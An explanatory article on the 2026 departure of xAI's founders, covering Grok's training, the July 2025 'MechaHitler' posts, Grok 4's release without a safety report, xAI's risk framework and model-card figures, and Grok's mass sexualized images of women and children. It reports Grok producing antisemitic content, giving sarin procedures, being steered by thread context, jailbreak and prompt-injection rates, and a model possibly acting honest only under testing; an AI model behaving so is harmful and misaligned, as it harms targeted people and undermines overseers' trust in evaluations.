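# The departure of xAI's founders in 2026

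## xAI and its twelve founders

Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two founders of Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI, resigned within about a day of each other in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted six of the twelve founders gone by then. By the end of March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

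xAI makes Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them, which people use through its own app and inside the social network X. The company kept the name xAI until July 2026, then became SpaceXAI, and since October 2026 has called itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

### What a frontier lab does

Musk wanted xAI to be a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the best capability available anywhere, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The standard is relative, so a lab that stops improving its models drops out of the group. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, uses a looser definition. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, defines a frontier model as a "leading-edge, sophisticated large language model, such as Grok", which is xAI's own model.

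Training such a model takes a large data centre, a great deal of text and two stages. The first and larger stage is pre-training. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. An optimization procedure then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens.

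Ba made his reputation with one of these procedures, Adam, which he and Diederik Kingma published in 2014. Adam adjusts each number by a separate amount, using running averages of the recent slopes and of their squares. In *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, Metz and McBride (2023) called the Adam paper the most cited in artificial intelligence, with 95,460 citations at the time.

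After pre-training, a model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training trains it to do both. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes the patterns behind high-scoring attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because a computer can check the answers. Long training of this kind produces a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The reasoning model described in xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) spends from a few seconds to several minutes on a problem, backtracks from errors and checks its own solution.

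xAI reported that turning on reasoning raised the score of its small model, Grok 3 mini, from 39.7% to 95.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Training may not account for the whole increase, since xAI also used extra computing power when the model answered. For the larger model's headline score on the 2025 exam, xAI drew 64 answers to each question and kept the most common one.

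### The twelve

xAI's founders divided the work partly along these lines. Manuel Kroiss led pre-training, Wu ran the reasoning team, and Kyle Kosic oversaw infrastructure, the machines and software on which training runs. Ba had charge of both research and safety. Others ended up with products. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* has Kroiss also leading Grok Code, the company's coding product, and Toby Pohlen helping to lead Macrohard, a project to build AI agents that would do the work of a whole software company.

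| Founder | Earlier employer | Main responsibility at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX | Chief executive |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | Chief engineer |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Research and safety |
| Tony (Yuhuai) Wu | Google | Reasoning |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | Pre-training; Grok Code |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Infrastructure |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | AI research |
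| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | Mathematical theory of neural networks |
| Guodong Zhang | University of Toronto | Grok Imagine (images and video) |
| Zihang Dai | Google | AI research |
| Toby Pohlen | Google DeepMind | Macrohard |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Operations, as Musk's aide |

Most of the team came from Google and its London laboratory DeepMind, according to the staff lists in Fortune (2023) and Benzinga. Szegedy had spent nearly 13 years at Google. Ba and Zhang came from the University of Toronto, and both had interned at DeepMind.

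The group was academically strong. In its launch announcement, xAI (2023) said its staff had contributed to some of the most widely used methods in the field. Besides Adam, it listed the discovery of adversarial examples, which Szegedy had worked on. These are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no change, yet a model gets them wrong. It also listed μTransfer, Yang's technique for tuning a model's settings on a small version and carrying them over to a large one. Digital Trends reported that Yang talked at launch of a "theory of everything" for large neural networks. Nordeen, the exception among the recruits, had been a technical programme manager on Tesla's self-driving team, according to The Asia Business Daily's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Leave Company After Three Years*, and Musk already trusted him.

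The number twelve comes from xAI's first website, on which Metz and McBride counted "12 men, including Musk". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI* gives the other eleven names as the site listed them. Newspapers that reported in February 2026 that half the founders had left meant six of twelve, counting Musk among the six who stayed. Without him, six of eleven recruits had left, slightly more than half.

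Press reports count from either twelve or eleven founders, sometimes in the same magazine. Nolan, writing for Fortune in February, counted from twelve. A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that nine of the "original 11 cofounders" had left. Some reports also mention eight, the number who left from January 2026 onwards. The headline of TelecomLive's *xAI final co-founder Ross Nordeen departs* wrongly gives that figure as the size of the whole group.

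### Purpose, legal form and ownership

Musk helped create OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and became one of its loudest critics, complaining that Microsoft in effect controlled it. In March 2023 he and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, incorporated a rival, xAI, in Nevada. That month Musk also joined a public call for developers to pause the training of powerful AI models. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a former OpenAI board member, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at anyone who signed such a call while trying to speed up their own effort.

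xAI announced its launch on 12 July 2023 and gave its goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe". In an April interview, which Engadget recalled at the launch, Musk had spoken of a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and by July his wording was "maximally truth-seeking". He contrasted this with what he called politically correct AI, which he thought was dangerous because it would mislead people.

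Musk also meant xAI's aim of understanding reality as a theory of safety. Dezeen's *Elon Musk launches xAI startup "to understand reality"* reports that he suggested an AI's curiosity would make it safer than an attempt to programme it with morality. But an AI could be curious about people without wishing them well, and his suggestion does little to address that possibility. xAI also took on Dan Hendrycks, who had a more conventional view of the danger, as an outside adviser. He was director of the Center for AI Safety, which had warned of existential risk from hurried AI development.

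Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* that xAI was a for-profit benefit corporation. This structure lets a company put its effect on society ahead of returns to shareholders. The Decoder quotes xAI's stated purpose, a "material positive impact on society and the environment", and adds that Nevada law required xAI each year to get an outside assessment of how well it was keeping the commitment and to issue a public report.

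xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI. The change drew little notice until CNBC reported it in August 2025; MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites the state's records for the date. By the time Grok ran into its worst public trouble, then, benefit-corporation law no longer obliged the company to account for its effect on society.

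At its launch, xAI said it was separate from X Corp, the parent of the social network X, but would work closely with it. On 28 March 2025, xAI bought X in an all-share deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt. Musk controlled both companies, and SpaceX accounts for the purchase as one between companies under common control. The deal secured a large audience and a constant supply of new text for Grok. The researchers had joined a small laboratory, but now worked for a group that also ran a social network and carried about $12 billion of that network's debt.

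Investors paid for xAI's computers. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, and roughly $10 billion in debt and equity in mid-2025. The Next Web reported that Tesla invested $2 billion in January 2026, at a valuation of about $230 billion. SpaceX acquired xAI within weeks.

### Grok from 2023 to 2025

Grok 1 appeared in November 2023, less than four months after the launch. In *Meet Grok*, Pringle (2023) presented it as a challenger to ChatGPT with "a bit of wit and a rebellious streak". Grok 1.5 followed in March 2024. Grok 2, in August 2024, was the first version that could generate images.

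xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. It trained the model on Colossus, the data centre it had built in Memphis, Tennessee, and said it used ten times the computing power of earlier leading models. Most of the increase in scale was in pre-training, but the release also included test versions of xAI's first reasoning models.

Grok 4, released on 9 July 2025, shifted the balance toward reinforcement learning. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on 200,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. To use that much hardware, the company had to collect problems with checkable answers far beyond mathematics and code. It also trained the model to use tools such as web search and a code interpreter while it reasoned. A more expensive version, Grok 4 Heavy, pursued several lines of thought in parallel. It scored 50.7% on the text-only part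 of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines. This was a frontier result in mid-2025, and xAI said that no model had reached 50% before.

Wu and Ba both endorsed this approach at the launch. Wu said the company was "putting a lot of compute into reasoning and RL [reinforcement learning]", and Ba credited Colossus with giving Grok 4 ten times more reinforcement learning than any rival model had received, according to R&D World. Wu and Ba, the first two founders to resign after the SpaceX takeover, were thus closely identified with the method behind xAI's strongest model up to then. A month after the launch, Musk announced Macrohard, which took the company into software agents and direct competition with the coding tools of OpenAI and Anthropic.

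### The line to Musk

There were few managers between the founders and Musk. According to TelecomLive, Kroiss reported directly to Musk. Nordeen did too, and The Information described him in November 2025 as Musk's de facto chief of staff. Titles were a poor guide to rank. In late 2023, Fortune listed both Nordeen and Babuschkin, who led the engineering, as members of the technical staff.

Standing at xAI depended on Musk's judgement, which could change quickly. The Information called his list of direct reports "often in flux". It described Wu and Zhang, whom Musk had promoted during 2025, as two of the most important people at the company. Wu resigned less than three months later, and Zhang had left by mid-March.

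Business Insider reported that after the departures, Musk at times managed dozens of people directly. Reporting straight to the owner is useful in a young laboratory, where a researcher may need a same-day decision about thousands of chips. It also meant that a founder who thought a deadline unrealistic or a release premature could probably raise this only with Musk.

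## The first four founders to leave, June 2024 to January 2026

xAI had lost four founders before Wu and Ba resigned. Kyle Kosic went first, in the spring of 2024, followed by Christian Szegedy and Igor Babuschkin in 2025 and Greg Yang in January 2026. None of them publicly criticised the company on the way out.

### Kyle Kosic

Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, left OpenAI for xAI in 2023 and returned to OpenAI about a year later. His LinkedIn profile dated his departure from xAI to April, but many accounts put it in the middle of 2024, probably because *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left* (Mathews, 2024) broke the news on 28 June. OpenAI confirmed that it had rehired him but declined to comment further. Neither xAI nor Kosic answered Fortune's questions, so his reason for leaving is unknown.

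The timing was awkward for xAI, which was about a month from announcing its May 2024 funding round at a $24 billion valuation. Slides for prospective investors had presented Kosic as a founding member who worked on automation, scalability and distributed computing. Distributed computing means splitting one job, such as training a model, across many machines and keeping them coordinated even when some fail. xAI had about 100 employees at the time and had not yet built Colossus. As far as Mathews could tell, everyone else from the original team was still at the company.

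In 2026 Kosic moved again, to Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos and the scientist Vik Bajaj had started in November 2025 with $6.2 billion in funding. It applies AI to engineering and manufacturing in fields including computers, cars and spacecraft, and aims to build systems that learn from physical trial and error as well as from text.

### Christian Szegedy

Szegedy left in 2025, but reports disagree about the month. Nolan gives February, as does De Laurentiis in *Elon Musk increasingly alone. Two more co-founders leave xAI*. The Information, writing in August 2025, much closer to the event, gave May. The two reports that give February were written a year after he left and may rest on the same earlier coverage. Szegedy was the second founder to leave, whichever month is correct.

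He left to work on formal mathematics, according to Audible's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math*, the summary of a podcast interview with him. In formal mathematics, people write every definition and proof step in a language such as Lean, which a computer can check. This takes so long that most published proofs have no formal version. Szegedy specializes in autoformalization, in which an AI system translates a proof from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean and runs the checker. If the checker rejects a step, the system revises it and tries again. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original theorem, because the checker tests only whether the proof establishes that formal statement.

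The subject is close to what xAI's own reasoning team was doing. Scoring only a model's final answer can reward a faulty argument that reaches the correct answer, and many proofs have no final answer to score. Lean checks the argument itself. Szegedy also sees this as a way to make AI safer. In TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he contrasted the informal reasoning of current language models, which can be mistaken or subverted, with reasoning that a machine can prove correct.

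By September 2025 Szegedy was chief scientist at Morph Labs, and he later worked at Math Inc. Math Inc.'s system, Gauss, formalized the strong prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a given number and limits the error. Gauss took two weeks to do what human experts had expected to take another year. Scientific American reports that Gauss also turned a proof about the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions into around 120,000 lines of Lean, working only from the published paper. An undated page from AletheAI, a company that applies AI to mathematics and science, lists Szegedy as co-founder and chief executive, so he may have moved again.

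All this work fits the reason he gave for leaving, which makes that reason easy to believe, but it doesn't show whether he could have done the same research at xAI.

### Igor Babuschkin

Babuschkin was the most senior of the four. As chief engineer, he was responsible for engineering, infrastructure and applied projects. He said he had written many of xAI's early training tools, and he was proud of how quickly the company built its Memphis supercomputer, which he said took 120 days.

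On 13 August 2025, Babuschkin announced on X that it was his last day. He planned to start Babuschkin Ventures, a firm that would support AI safety research and invest in start-ups. The Decoder's *A conversation with Max Tegmark* reports that he traced the decision to a dinner with Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark, like Musk, had supported the 2023 call for a pause in AI training. At the dinner, Tegmark showed him a photograph of his two young sons and asked how people could build AI that would let children like them flourish.

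Babuschkin and Musk parted on friendly terms. Babuschkin praised Musk for having warned about powerful AI for years, and Musk replied, "We wouldn't be here without you", according to SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, is leaving the company* (2025).

Babuschkin announced his departure about a month after Grok praised Hitler on X, and The Decoder thought the timing pointed to internal tension or ethical concern. That is possible, since he was xAI's chief engineer and was leaving to fund safety work. But he did not link the two events himself, and a growing concern for safety might have led him to leave even without the Grok incident.

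His next venture makes his departure harder to read as a protest about safety. On 20 April 2026 he incorporated River AI, a company that helps businesses train their own models. Forbes reported in May that he was seeking up to $1 billion and intended to put in as much as $100 million himself. In August River AI announced $1.1 billion in funding. The Next Web's *River AI raised $1.1bn* reports that General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the round and that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part.

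River's customers start from an open-weight model, whose trained numbers anyone can download, and adapt it with reinforcement learning or low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. A layer that connects 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying two narrow matrices. If each is 16 numbers wide, the pair holds 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many, so training needs far less memory. River says a customer can finish a complex reinforcement learning run in 15 to 20 minutes without an infrastructure team.

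River AI describes its approach as aligning AI "directly to each user" instead of fitting one model to billions of people. This approach reflects a view about who should control AI, and someone who fears that a few laboratories will hold too much power could call it a safety measure. It does little about users who want to do harm, since the training that adapts an open model for a company can also remove its refusals. The funding announcement has nothing about safety research. Babuschkin may have been sincere in August 2025 and changed his plans over the next eight months. Still, his largest venture since leaving xAI is an AI training business, with a founding team drawn partly from xAI and Tesla.

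### Greg Yang

Yang, the mathematician who studied the theory of large neural networks, stepped back on 20 January 2026 after learning that he had Lyme disease, a tick-borne bacterial infection. He had been tired for months without knowing why. He said on X that he would immediately become an informal adviser and "go founder mode on my health", according to *xAI cofounder is taking a step back*. Press counts of the departed founders include him despite this advisory role.

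Yang brought up the workload himself, without blaming Musk or the company. He thought he had probably caught Lyme disease long before, and that the symptoms became noticeable only after he pushed himself "hard building xAI" and weakened his immune system. Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk's Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) quotes the passage. This is his own explanation, and a diagnosis cannot confirm that overwork brought on the symptoms, but it is still first-hand testimony about how hard he worked.

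### The executives and Musk's advisers

Babuschkin left around the same time as several senior managers. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned in July 2025. Mike Liberatore, xAI's chief financial officer, left in late July after joining in April. Robert Keele, the general counsel, left in early August after a little over a year. *The exit of Elon Musk's xAI CFO* (Estrada, 2025) also lists the departure of Raghu Rao, a senior lawyer.

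Two of them spoke about why they left, or at least about what the job had been like. Keele wrote on LinkedIn that he did not see enough of his two toddlers. Gizmodo's *What's Driving the Turnover at Musk's AI Startup?* reports that he called the work a dream but also mentioned "daylight between our worldviews", meaning his own and Musk's. His post included an AI-generated video of a lawyer screaming while shovelling molten coal. Liberatore, who went on to OpenAI, said he spent 102 days at xAI, in the office seven days a week and working more than 120 hours a week, or over 17 hours a day. He added that he loved working hard.

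The Wall Street Journal published a less good-humoured account in September, *Executives at xAI clashed with Musk advisers before departing* (Saeedy and Jin, 2025). It reported that several executives had left after disputes with Jared Birchall, the head of Musk's family office, Excession, and John Hering, another close adviser. The two men oversaw xAI's daily operations, while Musk made the final decisions. Some executives objected to how the two men were running the company and felt it had no formal chain of command. Some thought its financial projections were unrealistic. Executives also questioned why Excession was handling part of xAI's cash and accounting.

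Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, called any suggestion of improper finances "false and defamatory" and said that PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the accounts. This addresses only part of the complaint, because auditors examine past transactions, and a company with proper accounts can still forecast far too much revenue. On the company's side, only an unnamed person close to xAI defended the forecasts, saying that it had full confidence in them.

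Saeedy and Jin relied on unnamed sources and did not identify the executives who had clashed with the advisers. They named Babuschkin among the people who had recently left, but their account does not establish that he was one of those executives. A Financial Times article later that month, which appeared as The Irish Times' *Elon Musk hit by exodus of senior staff over burnout and politics* (2025), cited sources who said Liberatore had clashed with members of Musk's inner circle over corporate structure and tough financial targets. One of the sources also objected to safety decisions that Musk loyalists were making.

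Liberatore's position was difficult from the start. Fortune had listed Birchall as xAI's chief financial officer in November 2023, and Birchall was still helping to run the company when Liberatore took over the role. Musk then chose an ally, Anthony Armstrong, as the next finance chief. Armstrong was a former Morgan Stanley banker who had helped Musk buy Twitter. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Names Ex-Morgan Stanley Banker CFO of xAI, FT Says* (2025) dates the appointment to October.

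Wayt reported in *The People Running Elon Musk’s xAI* that Musk's closer involvement during 2025 had also led to frequent reorganizations, demotions and firings among the people building the models and products. Musk's other companies also lose senior people quickly. Michael Morris, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Estrada that turnover among Musk's direct reports at Tesla was 44%, against about 9% at Meta, Amazon and Netflix. The article gives no period for these figures, so they are useful for comparing the companies but not as a rate.

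### One cause or several

The founders' stated reasons for leaving had little in common. Szegedy wanted to pursue a research subject, Babuschkin wanted to fund safety work, and Yang was ill. Kosic gave no reason. None of the four has said that a shared grievance drove them out, and the reported disputes over cash and projections were closer to a finance chief's work than a researcher's.

However, their silence is weak evidence that they were content. The Financial Times spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees of Musk's companies and found that few people who leave criticise him, because they fear retribution. xAI also sued a former engineer in August 2025, accusing him of stealing trade secrets before he went to OpenAI. A founder with a complaint therefore had good reason to keep it private and post a thank-you note.

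Workload is the most likely common factor, since Yang, Keele and Liberatore all mentioned it unprompted. But only one of the three was a founder, and long hours had been part of the job from the start. Such hours could wear people down over time without explaining why someone left when they did.

Ordinary turnover could explain the four departures. Between the launch in July 2023 and Yang's announcement, the eleven recruits had spent a combined total of roughly 25 years at xAI and four had left, or about one departure for every six years of a founder's time. At that rate, about one of the remaining seven would have left over the whole of 2026, but all seven left within ten weeks.

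## Grok's failures and xAI's safety measures before February 2026

Safety is one explanation people have offered for the departures of early 2026. By then, outsiders could already judge xAI's safety work from its own documents and Grok's public behaviour, without relying on accounts from people who had worked there. Most of the evidence dates from July 2025 onwards.

Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, had caused problems earlier in 2025. In February, an xAI engineer told the chatbot to censor posts that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok kept raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, and it questioned how many Jews the Nazis had killed. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt, promised constant monitoring and new controls on who could edit it, and began publishing the text. Users of X spotted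 both problems first, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

### The "MechaHitler" posts of July 2025

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that an update that weekend told the chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI attributed the worst of Grok's behavior after that to a second change. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored a set of old instructions. One told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post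 it was answering, reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

These instructions made Grok easy to manipulate. Each hateful post in a thread became part of the context that Grok was instructed to match, so users could push it further with each reply. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the Texas floods "future fascists", according to PolitiFact (2025). Grok pointed to the surname in its reply and, when users asked what it meant, produced a string of antisemitic stereotypes. When one user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character.

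The update was live for about 16 hours before xAI stopped Grok's text replies on the afternoon of 8 July. Engineers then looked for the cause by removing parts of the system and checking whether the fault disappeared. They deleted the old code, restructured the surrounding system and published the new prompt. xAI also removed the weekend's "politically incorrect" line and said it would block hate speech before Grok posted it. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

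Musk gave a different diagnosis on 12 July, writing that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post. The two accounts are compatible, since pre-training on internet text can make a model capable of such replies and a prompt can make them likely. But if Musk was right, deleting a few lines removed the trigger without removing the model's tendency to produce such replies. xAI's account also does not explain why nobody caught the behaviour by testing the update first. The controls it had promised in May were meant to stop unauthorized edits, so a routine code update could bypass them.

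### Grok 4 arrives without a safety report

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after it had stopped the chatbot's replies. Frontier labs usually publish a model card, also called a system card, with a major release. It reports how the company tested the model, what dangerous abilities the tests found and what the company did about them. xAI published nothing of the kind and did not answer questions about whether a card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The company had never joined the promises that several rivals made at the White House in 2023. It had, however, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which included being open about models' capabilities and risk assessments.

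Safety researchers at two competitors objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry ‘reckless’ safety culture at Elon Musk’s xAI* notes that xAI's rivals had inconsistent records too: OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro months late. Marks conceded that the other labs had problems, but argued that they at least did some safety assessment before release and documented the findings.

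Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible* that Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety adviser, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results, and his reply did not address the complaint that nobody outside the company could check the tests or see whether the results had called for more safeguards.

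Some of Grok 4's faults were visible without any report. When users asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web, found the previous week's jokes and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it was xAI's product and looked up what Musk had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt to stop both behaviors. It would probably have found them before launch by asking the finished product a few routine questions.

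### The Risk Management Framework

xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August, six weeks after Grok 4 came out. A document of this type sets out in advance which dangers a company will test for and how it will respond. By December 2025, twelve companies including xAI had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI had issued a draft in February and promised a new version within three months.

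The framework covers two risks, malicious use and loss of control. Malicious use means that someone uses Grok to do serious harm, and xAI concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control means that an AI system escapes its developers' direction. xAI called such scenarios speculative but committed to measuring traits that might make them more likely, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

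For biological and chemical weapons, xAI identified steps that an attacker would have to complete, from planning and evading supply controls to laboratory methods. Filters scan conversations for these topics and return a short refusal. xAI relied on the model's ordinary refusal training to guard against cyberattacks, because outside testers had found Grok less capable than a human professional. It judged the nuclear risk acceptable because states guard the materials and the secret knowledge.

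xAI set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The first was that Grok answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, drawn from an internal test that xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The second was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. MASK puts each question to the model twice, once in a setting that rewards a lie and once neutrally. In one item the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the number of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, divided by the total number of questions.

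*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that meeting this second condition is almost no evidence about loss of control. A model with hidden aims would have good reason to appear honest during testing, and MASK mainly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions pressure it to. xAI acknowledges in its framework that a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, which supports the objection. The limit is also looser than it sounds, because refusals and evasions count as not lying. Grok 2, for example, lied on 63% of the questions and was honest on only 14%.

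The document leaves the most important decisions open. It names no person or body with the power to stop a release, and it does not specify whether the 1-in-20 limit applies when users try to trick the model. Most of the emergency measures, including shutting down a dangerous system, are steps that xAI "may" take. The company also allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh a risk that a benchmark had identified. It counted Grok's presence on X as a safety measure because the public could comment on its answers and staff could react quickly, even though Grok had posted antisemitic content there for 16 hours in July.

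This kind of vagueness was common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all the companies it assessed below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. xAI did give two numbers that were specific enough for outsiders to check.

### The Grok 4 model card and the limits in practice

The Grok 4 model card carries the same date as the framework. The main figures in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) are these:

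| Test | Grok 4's result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0%, or up to 1% with a jailbreak | None given |
| Harmful multi-step tasks answered (AgentHarm) | 14% | None given |
| Attempts to hijack the model that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 2% | None given |
| Dishonest answers (MASK) | 43% | xAI's limit: below 50% |
| Practical virology questions answered correctly (VCT) | 60% to 71% | Human experts: 22.1% |
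| Errors found in laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 44% to 47% | Human experts: 38.4% |
| Hacking challenges solved (CyBench) | 43% | None given |

A jailbreak is wording meant to get around a model's refusals. xAI removed the safeguards before it ran the biology and hacking tests, so those scores measure what the model knows rather than what it would tell an ordinary user. The virology comparison is rough because xAI used only the text questions from a test that also has images. Even so, xAI called biology the area of highest concern.

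xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (February 2025) suggested limiting a model's knowledge of hazardous biology. It gave example limits of 15% on a virology test and 65% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, on which Grok 4 later scored 87%. The draft did not make clear whether the limits applied to a model with or without its safeguards. The final framework dropped these figures and limited only what the model would answer, so protection against weapons misuse came to depend on refusals and filters.

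The LessWrong post questions whether xAI's safety measures worked. A week after xAI published the card, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin. By the following week, it refused. One possible reason for the mismatch with xAI's near-zero figure is that the company tested requests with clear criminal intent, which a dangerous question need not show. The post also reports that xAI had quietly deleted the UK AI Security Institute's name from the card while keeping the claim that outside testers had found Grok's hacking ability limited.

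The card does not settle the July dispute either. Its refusal and honesty figures are for the version on sale in August, with a system prompt that xAI had strengthened, so they do not show what the company knew about the model it released on 9 July. It is plausible that xAI had run some of the card's tests early, because Hendrycks is a co-author of four of them: AgentHarm, VCT, MASK and WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

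xAI broke its own honesty limit within days. Its next model, Grok Code Fast 1, gave dishonest answers to 71.9% of the MASK questions, and xAI released it anyway. The company reasoned that programmers would use the model for coding and that its dangerous capabilities were weaker than Grok 4's. That may be a fair estimate of the risk, but the framework had made no exception for coding models. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) also puts the success rate of hijacking attempts at 26.9%, against 2% for Grok 4, and hijacking is a serious weakness in a model that works inside a customer's software.

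xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports that the biology filter missed 3% of restricted requests, and 20% when the tester added a prompt injection, which is planted text that tries to override the model's instructions. The chemistry filter missed none without an injection and 12% with one. These figures do not prove a breach of the 1-in-20 limit, because the model may still refuse a request that the filter misses. Whether Grok 4.1 met the limit depends heavily on whether the limit covers attempts to trick the system.

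xAI (2025) replaced the framework on 30 December with a version written to comply with California's new transparency law for frontier AI. It kept both numerical limits. It also adopted the state's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. By that date Grok was already causing harm of a kind that neither limit measured.

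### Sexualized images of women and children

xAI had been adding sexual content to its products for months. In July 2025 it launched a sexualized animated companion, and in August a "Spicy Mode" for explicit images. On 29 December, X offered its users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People sent the chatbot's account photographs of women and children and asked it to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or change their poses. Grok complied and posted the results publicly.

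The cause was simpler than in July. xAI had let users of a social network edit other people's photographs, and its safeguards did not reliably stop them from undressing the people pictured. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the Grok account admitted to "lapses in safeguards", but a post from a chatbot's account is weak evidence of what the company had concluded. An X spokesperson put the responsibility on users and said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Yet the Grok 4 model card had listed child sexual abuse material among the things the model's filters rejected, so xAI had recognized the danger at least four months earlier.

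The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in the eleven days from 29 December, and used an AI system to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. The analysis classed 12,995 images as sexualized, and 101 of the sampled images as sexualized pictures of people who were probably children. Scaling up is a matter of multiplying each share by the total:

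- 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million sexualized images
- 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000 sexualized images of children

With a random sample of this size, chance would shift the first figure by only about 1% in either direction. The second is based on far fewer images and could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The classifier's mistakes could cause larger errors, especially when it judges age from appearance. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts. Its total therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures that Grok created from text, so the number of real victims remains unknown.

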